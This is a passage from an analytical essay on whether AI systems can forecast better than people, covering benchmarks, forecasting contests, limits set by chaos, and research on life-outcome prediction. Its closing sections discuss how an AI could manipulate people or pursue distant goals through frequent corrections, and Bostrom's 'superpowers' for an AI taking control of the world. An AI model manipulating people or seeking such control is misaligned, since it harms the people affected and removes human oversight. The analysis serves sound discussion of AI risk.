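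The dispute over these harnesses began before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness had held back the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the test were not allowed but general settings available to all customers were fair (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

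The right figure for measuring progress since March is 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, came from different harnesses. The 99.9% is more informative about what Astra can do in practice, since customers can use Astra with its memory features on.

Astra's notes contained a compact world model of each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. In a separate test where it could also write and run programs, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. MuZero also learned world models of games, but only through extensive training on each one. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

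This is strong evidence that a general model's foresight can extend to situations it has not practised. The evidence would be stronger if the format had been secret, since developers could have spent months training models on similar games. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. An action has the same effect every time, and the player can learn that effect by trying it. The pneumonia researchers couldn't test predictions by sending asthmatics home.

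No one trained an adversary to look for games that Astra would misjudge, either. Tseng and colleagues cite evidence that language models, which are much more general than KataGo, also fail badly on inputs designed to trick them. General training may therefore help a machine predict well in more situations without removing its blind spots.

### Long tasks and distant consequences

Simulated businesses are closer to the bottle factory because their decisions have delayed effects. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, a model runs a vending machine over a long simulated period, ordering stock, waiting for deliveries, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the first published tests, some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some misread delivery schedules or forgot what they had ordered, much as people in the beer game ignored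 the beer on its way to them.

Those models are now old, and newer ones have made much more money. But a large profit is ambiguous evidence of foresight, because a model that sets a bad price can see the next day's sales and change it. It can do well by keeping careful records and correcting mistakes quickly. The simulated customers also respond in ways the designers decided in advance, whereas real customers and competitors may do things no designer thought of.

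A better-known measure of long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

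Despite its name, METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, not how far ahead it can predict. Most of the tasks involve software, where a model can run its code, read the error message and try again, so finishing a long one doesn't require seeing far ahead. The measure also doesn't cover what the finished work causes afterwards.

Some short tasks have distant consequences. Setting the bottle factory to full output might take its owner a minute, and the bankruptcy comes six months later. By METR's measure this is a one-minute task, and a model succeeds if it changes the setting correctly. To test the model's foresight, someone would have to ask it beforehand how many unsold bottles would be in the warehouse in June.

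## People and machines forecasting the same events

In forecasting contests, people and AI systems predict events before anyone knows the outcome, so the answers can't leak as they can in tests on past events. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review from the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a test on 177 past questions in which one system beat a human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better). But the system's search results may have contained some of the answers, and its developers had applied a statistical correction to its probabilities but not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

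The results of live contests in 2026 ranged from an outright AI victory to a tiny human lead. The contests differed in who took part, what information forecasters had and how organisers added up the scores.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on a new set of 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, interest rates and counts of violent incidents. The other half are "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events. For dataset questions, it helps to look up a lot of past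 data, which machines do well.

The superforecasters answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. Since the AI systems have mostly answered others, the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the calculation for market questions through the benchmark's published code:

Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

To score the market, the institute treats its price on the day forecasts were due as a probability. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the market scores 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, for an adjusted score of −0.03, and one who said 70% scores 0.09, for an adjusted score of +0.05. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

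In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked, Cassi's system, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually call a difference real only when the p-value is below 0.05.

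Failing to find a difference between two forecasters is a weaker result than showing that they are equally good, especially with little data. Only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved by August, yet those 57 counted as much toward the overall score as their 521 resolved dataset questions. The institute itself warned that its comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that new outcomes could change the ranking, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

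AI matched the benchmark's human score sooner than people expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat that score by 2028, and the median expert predicted 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many respondents thought an early AI win would be weak evidence of real forecasting ability.

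### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the July claim within days. Its article *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared steadily improving machines with a single human performance from two years earlier. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The company's earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, says the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people answering each one.

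The superforecasters' lack of teamwork could matter because the gap between them and Cassi is so small. On market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was slightly better, at −0.0220. The Good Judgment Project found that teamwork improved accuracy by about 10%. If it had done the same here, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0747, or −0.0256 after adjustment, putting them ahead of Cassi. However, the 10% figure comes from ordinary volunteers, and the superforecasters' result already benefits from taking the median of several people's answers.

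A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* argued that comparing one AI model with a crowd's median forecast is unfair to the AI, since a crowd usually beats its typical member. This objection is weaker for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Differences between the questions seem to have mattered less, at least for market questions. Dominus found that forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so a favourable mix of questions could have improved one side's score. But correcting for the mix changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Good Judgment has a stronger complaint about dataset questions, because AI developers now know where these questions come from and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters answered them without preparation.

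Some systems may also outscore the superforecasters by luck, because the benchmark tests so many. If 20 systems were all slightly worse than the superforecasters and each had an independent 5% chance of outscoring them, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Luck may explain why four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 on a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions. By mid-April, three of them had fallen below as more questions resolved. But by July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. Luck is a less likely explanation for so many, although systems that answer the same questions can all be lucky together.

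Having a new group of superforecasters answer the same questions as current AI systems would settle much of this. The institute planned such a round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment wants any new test to let people update their forecasts and to let real decision-makers choose the topics.

### The market price in the prompt

ForecastBench shows every forecaster, including the superforecasters, the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. One superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. A forecaster can therefore do well on market questions by repeating the market's price.

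OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did almost exactly that. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The institute also ran its own baseline models, which lack the research tools of the leading systems, with and without the price. The results use its Brier Index, which converts a Brier score, after any difficulty adjustment, to a scale where higher is better:

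Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The models' median score was 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price itself would have scored about 70.9. Nearly all of the models' apparent foresight therefore came from the market price, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was reliably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price provided in the benchmark and had a better Brier score (0.0767 against 0.0843). This made the test stricter than the essay suggests when it describes the entries as losing to the price they had been given. On the published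 leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored better than copying the older price would have, though some may have done so by luck.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the newer price convincingly, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two need no correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its baseline in 2024, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already doing well on the same leaderboard.

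The institute had itself reported that models do better when given the market price, and it publishes a separate leaderboard without prices. Dominus mainly objects to how other people use the scores. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since two accurate forecasters will often agree. But a system that relies on market prices will also share the market's mistakes. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters beat the market in a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, while an AI system only matched it. In September 2025 the superforecasters were certain of a cut, which did happen. The market's probability was in the low 90s, and the AI's was below 90% before it moved closer. This is weak evidence of better human judgement, because the test covers just over a dozen decisions since November 2024 and the gaps are small.

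Some AI developers seem to beat market prices when betting real money. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio there grew by 6% between June and September. A trader can choose to bet only when the price looks wrong, whereas a ForecastBench entry has to answer every question, so a system could be profitable without forecasting better than the market on average. Reported profits are also selective evidence, because developers who lose money have little reason to publicise it.

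### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus avoids several of these problems in its FutureEval tournaments by giving people and machines the same new questions at the same time. In spring 2026, 173 forecasting bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

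Metaculus compares a team of professionals with a team of the ten best bots. It chooses those bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't get into the team by being lucky on the shared ones. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the head-to-head score is:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

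Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the bots gave it 70% and the professionals 80%, the score is 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table combines the history in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with the latest result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

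| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) |

In mid-2025 the bots gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and by summer 2026 about 0.3% less. The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap, which is good evidence of a large improvement between those dates. The further gain between spring and summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784), as could the professionals' remaining lead (p = 0.935). But the summer result is also compatible with either team being several points better.

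Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's professionals had led "by a large margin" in every contest. That was true of the results up to mid-2025, but not of the spring result.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Metaculus considers these rankings less reliable than the team scores, because luck is more likely to misplace someone when many people and bots are ranked.

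In the spring results, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though the comparison included only 21 numerical questions.

Averaging forecasts helped the bots only when the team was small. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. In summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08. The weaker bots apparently made the same mistakes too often for averaging to cancel them out.

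### Why an AI could win the Metaculus Cup

An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in the same summer as the −0.26 result. AIs finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Cup is Metaculus's most popular tournament for people, and bots can enter but can't win prizes.

The two results are compatible, partly because the Cup has only about fifty questions. Suppose one forecaster is on average 2 points per question better than another, but the gap between them typically varies by about 30 points from question to question. Over 50 independent questions, the weaker forecaster finishes ahead about 32% of the time. Over 300 questions, this falls to 12%. With hundreds of entrants, the people and bots at the top have usually been lucky as well as skilful. For example, Preseen's system finished third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in summer.

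The Cup also lets anyone enter, so its winner has not necessarily beaten the ten professionals of FutureEval. It rewards persistence more than FutureEval does, because Metaculus scores Cup forecasts over the time a question is open but does not require FutureEval bots to update theirs. A bot can check the news on every question every day, while most people have to fit the Cup around a job.

This persistence is an advantage for anyone who needs forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster working with Preseen, describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also reports that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters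 would make. He compares tournament successes like the Cup to exhibition matches.

In August, AIs held five of the top ten places in the Cup, including first, and repeated success is harder to attribute to luck than one win. Together with FutureEval, this is good evidence that the best AI systems forecast short-term events about as well as very good human forecasters, but not that they are better than the best people working as a team. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* therefore slightly overstates the case in saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance, unless "equal" allows for a gap of several points either way.

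### What the contests leave out

Contests need questions that resolve soon. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved between January and May. ForecastBench includes questions about periods of up to ten years, but its human comparison began in 2024, so the longer questions are still open. AI may be as good as people at forecasting the next three months, but nobody yet has the results to show whether it is worse or much better at forecasting the next ten years.

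The contests also don't test whether a system can predict what an action will cause. The closest test uses conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article of November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The institute's staff expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters, but they were still building a benchmark to measure it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports Cassi's reply that it was confident in its conditional forecasts and already sold them to institutions. The sales show that customers expect the forecasts to be useful, but don't show whether the forecasts are accurate.

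Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead someone choosing an action, as the asthmatics' low death rate could have misled a hospital. A weak economy in 2027 might be more likely if the Democrats win the 2026 elections, but only because a weak economy in 2026 helps them win and then continues. To isolate the effect of the election, a forecaster would have to compare cases where the economy and other relevant conditions were the same. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask a person to forecast, but an AI could do it at a modest cost. The AI could still get the causes wrong or leave out the condition that matters most.

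The institute is developing a way to test such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can measure the true effect of a decision by saving a game, changing only that decision and playing on from the same point many times, which is impossible with a real event such as an election. Good results in Freeciv would be encouraging, but they would not show whether the same system understands a real economy.

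Contest averages can also hide a subject in which everyone makes the same mistake. Top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, during the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among their failures. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so a single surprise proves little. Repeated surprises in the same direction are more worrying, though they may all come from one misjudgement.

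Finally, the organisers choose the questions in ForecastBench, the Metaculus contests and the Good Judgment Project. These don't test how well people or machines choose questions, so overlooking an event that isn't on the list doesn't lower anyone's score. Good Judgment reports that when it asked leading AI models to write questions on complex topics, the questions relied on data that nobody collects, had ambiguous criteria and missed the political context that would make an answer useful. The trial was informal, and the company has an interest in the result.

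## How much of the future anyone can predict

The contests between people and machines can't show how much better either could get at forecasting, because neither forecasts perfectly. That depends on whether the world can be predicted better than people predict it (premise 3).

### Errors that double

Some systems, such as the weather, are hard to predict even for someone who knows exactly how they work. Two days with almost identical weather can lead to very different weeks, because small differences grow. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and they call systems with this property chaotic.

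Suppose a forecaster's error at the start is e₀ and errors double every T days. After t days the error is:

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E. Setting e(t) equal to E and solving for t gives the horizon:

Horizon = T × log₂(E / e₀)

Suppose errors double every 2 days, the forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.01 degrees, and a forecast is useless once it is 5 degrees out. The error limit E is then 500 times the starting error e₀, so the horizon is 2 × log₂ 500, or about 18 days. Each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurement adds only 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days.

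A more intelligent forecaster may build better instruments and make fewer calculation mistakes, but it can't change how quickly errors double, because that depends on the weather itself. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines this limit with limits on what a reasoning system can prove, and argues that no algorithm can verify its own maximum prediction horizon in every case. An algorithm may still estimate its horizon well in a particular case, as a weather service does by checking how its past ten-day forecasts turned out.

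### Superintelligence without omniscience

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson apply chaos theory to AI in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, part of an investigation for the research group AI Impacts. They imagine a superintelligence that has unlimited capacity to think but must obey the laws of physics. It couldn't far outperform humans at noughts and crosses, which people already play almost perfectly, or at a task so hard that no person or machine could ever do it well, although many people assume it would far outperform them at almost everything.

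They argue that chaos makes some predictions that hard. Every instrument has limited precision, every calculation has some numerical error, and quantum physics leaves an uncertainty about atoms that no instrument can remove. In a chaotic system, these tiny uncertainties eventually grow large enough to matter. After about ten days, historical averages for a place predict its weather better than simulations do. The simulations have improved at a steady rate, and the authors guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while each extra day has become exponentially harder to predict.

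Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in a given town on 14 March next year, but climate records give a good estimate of the chance. Such estimates fail in systems whose averages also change chaotically.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain may make human behaviour partly unpredictable. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody has established whether the brain as a whole does. If it does, even a superintelligence could not foresee some of a person's reactions, which might make the person harder to manipulate.

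One commenter wrote that the article confuses two claims, since an AI could be far from omniscient and still far more capable than people. His example was an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually able people, all thinking at 100 times human speed. He is right, and his objection narrows the argument to particular predictions. Another commenter objected that a machine with better measurements may partly predict a system that looks unpredictable to people. That is also true, but if the system is chaotic, the horizon formula shows that better measurements would extend the predictions only a little.

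The claim about manipulation is the weakest. As a third commenter pointed out, people already manipulate each other without superhuman intelligence. A fraudster only needs to predict that enough of the people he contacts will send money, not exactly what a victim will think.

### How children's lives turn out

Nobody has measured a doubling time for careers or elections, so researchers test how predictable human affairs are by having people try to predict them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an unusually thorough attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000.

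The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age 9. These came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children themselves, as well as psychological tests and visits to the home. For half of the families, participants could also see six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the household had faced eviction. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families. In all, 160 teams made valid entries, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored each entry as follows:

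R² = 1 − (squared errors of the entry) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect entry has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, which means their typical error was only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. For the other four outcomes they scored about 0.05, which means an error about 2.5% smaller.

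A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the truth, so combining them helped little.

Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers, gave two possible explanations in a bulletin from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They separated the error that a better model could remove from the irreducible error, which here means differences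 in outcome between children whose recorded data are identical.

In interviews, the researchers found several causes of irreducible error. A girl they call Bella did badly at school after her father died and her mother became depressed. Both events happened after the last data the teams could use. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but got 1.75, because that term he took his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. The study could have recorded other causes but didn't. For example, one girl got to school regularly during a difficult period because an elderly neighbour got her ready each morning.

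Asking more questions would reduce irreducible error, but a model would then have more to learn from the same number of children. Even with 1,000 variables, a fairly simple model that allows every pair to interact has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The Challenge therefore shows how well researchers could predict with this data and this many families, and a forecaster with better data may be able to do much better.

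### A limit that depends on the information

"Irreducible" always means irreducible with the information at hand. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) proves that a more complex model can reduce only the error that comes from using the available information badly. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) gives a minimum for how often any forecaster must be wrong:

P(wrong) ≥ (H − F − 1) / log₂ M

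Uncertainty about the future can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Sixteen equally likely outcomes have 4 bits of uncertainty. If the available information removes half a bit, every forecaster must be wrong at least 62.5% of the time. If better information removes 2 bits, the minimum falls to 25%. This minimum depends only on the number of possible outcomes, the uncertainty about them, and how much of that uncertainty the information removes. However intelligent a machine is, it can go below the minimum only by getting more information.

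When the available information has almost no predictive value, all methods reach about the same accuracy. The Fragile Families results fit this pattern, and *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, concludes that some individuals are intrinsically hard to predict whatever the algorithm. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the pattern could also have arisen from every team having the same data on too few families.

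Later studies have had mixed results. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best algorithm used basic social and demographic information to predict how long individuals would live, and its R² was only 0.013. By contrast, *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models predicted these outcomes from essays by British people born in 1958 about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. The result may not apply to pupils today, but it suggests how a machine could predict more than people can, by using information in millions of pages that no person has time to read.

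### Football, baseball and films

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, tested whether betting markets, which combine the knowledge of many people, predict much better than a simple formula. For American football, they used this one:

P(home team wins) = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) / 2

Home teams win 58% of the time. To estimate a home team's chance in a particular game, the formula adds half the difference between the two teams' win rates over their last 16 games. If the home team has won 12 of those and the visitors have won 8, the home team's chance is 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70%. The formula ignores injuries, weather and everything else about the game. For films, the researchers predicted opening-weekend revenue from the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film in the week before.

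The table shows root mean squared errors, a kind of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. Lower is better.

| What they predicted | No details of the game or film | Simple model | Market | Market's advantage over the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, points between the teams | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 3% |
| Films, logarithm of revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 6% |
| Baseball, probability of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | Too small to show |

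Goel and colleagues concluded that two or three facts give nearly all the predictive power in these areas, and that there may be severe limits to prediction. They considered the objection that sports leagues keep teams evenly matched, for example by capping what each can spend on salaries. When they looked only at football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, the Las Vegas betting market's error was 13.2 points and the simple model's was 13.5. The film results answer this objection better, since studios have no reason to make revenue hard to predict.

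However, a market and a simple model can be similarly accurate even if both are far from the limit of what anyone could predict. On the films' logarithmic scale, an error of 0.65 means that the market was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9. Some of that error may be irreducible, and some might have been avoided with information that neither method used. These were also very short-term forecasts. The researchers took the film market's prices from the day before release, so their results are weak evidence about how well anyone can predict events months away.

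### The dispute over forecasting's ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as a potentially superintelligent species. Astral Codex Ten quotes their claim that there are only a few real-world tasks in which human limits matter enough for AI to far surpass people, as it has in chess. They think that forecasting has a high level of unavoidable error, and that people are already close to that minimum. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

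*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's views, lists forecasting among the subjects on which their predictions have failed or soon will. The near-tie between bots and professionals in Metaculus's 2026 tournaments doesn't settle the disagreement, because AI systems may be levelling off near the human limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or on their way past it.

Daniel Reeves, a co-author of the 2010 study, agrees with them about forecasting but not about AI in general. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he writes that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. He expects AI to become slightly better than the best people at forecasting but vastly better at most other things, including mathematics and programming. He compares judging AI's potential by its forecasting to judging it by Candy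 Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites irreducible uncertainty as a reason to think fears of an all-powerful superintelligence are exaggerated. If Reeves is right, that doesn't follow, because an AI could be little better than people at forecasting and still far better at designing weapons or writing software.

Reeves also weakens his claim that not even a superintelligence could do much better than a very simple rule. In a footnote, he writes that "maybe all bets are off" for an actual superintelligence and that his claim is about the next couple of years. A limit caused by chaos should apply to a superintelligence too, so if a superintelligence could escape the limit, at least some of the present error comes from the forecasters.

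Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the 3% advantage in football looks small only because football is so hard to predict. Knowing the two teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as the records did.

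He also compares how much good forecasters improve on the score for saying 50% every time. The football market's Brier score was about 0.04 better, while Metaculus's professionals were about 0.13 better on mostly geopolitical questions. This gap is a good reason not to apply the football limit to world events. But part of the gap comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and it doesn't measure how much uncertainty remains in the hard ones.

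### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander estimates how good the best possible AI could be at forecasting by using a Metaculus scale on which random guessing scores about −20, the best AI systems 30, professional forecasters 35, and perfect foresight about 100. He gives Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, 40 to 50. He then makes several alternative assumptions, which he calls anchors. Each assumes that AI's eventual lead over the best people will match some earlier improvement.

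One anchor is the market's lead over the simple models in 2010, and another is Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters. The last comes from chess, where computers can now give the best human players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to 3 pawns, about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he uses three times the difference between Samotsvety and the professionals as the anchor.

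He converts each result into a probability. Suppose skilled forecasters have set a market at 50%, and the event then happens. The table shows the probability the best possible AI would have given the event, on average.

| Anchor | Best possible score | AI's average probability | Forecasts that would give this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets against simple models | 56 | 54% | 64% on half the questions, 36% on the rest |
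| Samotsvety against superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 67% on half, 33% on the rest |
| Computers against people at chess | 85 | 62% | 74% on half, 26% on the rest |

The last column shows why 54% is better than it sounds. Suppose the market puts 200 questions at 50%, and a well-calibrated AI puts 100 of them at 64% and the other 100 at 36%. Then 64 events happen in the first group and 36 in the second. The AI's average forecast for the 100 events that happen is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. Its Brier score is 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. The AI's Brier scores in the other two rows are 0.22 and 0.19.

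The numbers behind the anchors are rough, as Alexander says in his footnotes. He guessed some of the reference scores with help from AI, and the scale stretches some differences more than others. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and one reviewer thought 40 was more realistic in messy conditions. With a score of 50, Samotsvety leads the professionals by 15 points, and adding another 15 gives the anchor of 65. With 40, the lead would be 5 points and that anchor would drop to 45. The chess anchor would drop from 85 to about 55, which is 40 plus three times the 5-point lead.

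Chess is also a poor guide to irreducible uncertainty, because both players see the whole board and nothing happens by chance. A chess player could in principle avoid every error, but an unknown part of a forecaster's error is unavoidable.

The other two anchors have a similar problem. They measure how much forecasting improved in the past, but not how much avoidable error is left. Alexander's calculation would give the same numbers even if people had already reached the limit of what can be predicted. He acknowledges that AI's gains could be much larger or smaller than those of past methods, so his estimates are better read as examples of what would be moderate progress.

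He expects the trend to settle the question within about two years. Astral Codex Ten estimates that AI forecasting is improving by 0.9 points a month on this scale. At that rate, the best systems would rise from 30 to about 52 in two years, just above his highest figure for Samotsvety. If they reached that score, it would refute the claim that people are near the limit. A plateau at 35 would be harder to interpret, because AI systems that all read the same public news might stop improving until someone gave them better information.

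### Predicting a system and steering it

A low limit on prediction would not necessarily limit what an AI could achieve. No model predicted Charles's bad grades, and Lundberg and colleagues do not report that his mother foresaw them either. But she could see how his schooling was going and change it. When she became concerned, she banned him from studying in the basement, and his grades recovered.

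Frequent corrections can keep a chaotic system under control without long-range prediction. Suppose a system drifts away from where its controller wants it, and the drift doubles every 2 days. If nobody intervenes, a drift of 1 unit grows to about 1,000 units after 20 days. A controller who brings it back to 1 unit every day needs to predict only one day ahead, and the drift never exceeds about 1.4 units, even over a year.

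A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that a pinball's path soon becomes unpredictable, but an expert player keeps the ball where the next shot can control it. Another noted that chaos can help a controller, because a very small push can have a large effect later. But the controller has to keep watching and correcting. A third commenter added that a chaotic system stops following the plan once the controller loses contact with it, so someone being manipulated by an AI might shake off its influence by spending some time out of its reach.

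The manager of Wiener's bottle factory doesn't have to know in January how many bottles people will buy in June. The manager can count the unsold stock every week and cut production when it grows. The limits chaos puts on long-range prediction are therefore less reassuring than they might seem, because an AI could pursue a distant goal through a long series of short-range predictions. People can steer in the same way, as long as they notice what is happening soon enough to respond.

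The longer a correction takes to work, the further ahead the controller has to predict. If it takes 10 days, a drift that doubles every 2 days grows 32-fold in that time, and the controller has to choose a correction that allows for that growth. The beer-game players waited three or four weeks for deliveries, so they needed to look only about a month ahead, and most of them failed to do so.

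## Whether better prediction lets a machine outmanoeuvre people

The beer-game players had no opponents, but premise 4 (that better prediction gives an advantage over people who can respond) concerns contests in which the other side also predicts and corrects its mistakes.

### The stronger player

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter on them, lists improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing, the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, is the closest to foresight. One superpower may lead to others. For example, an AI that is very good at AI research could give itself better social skills.

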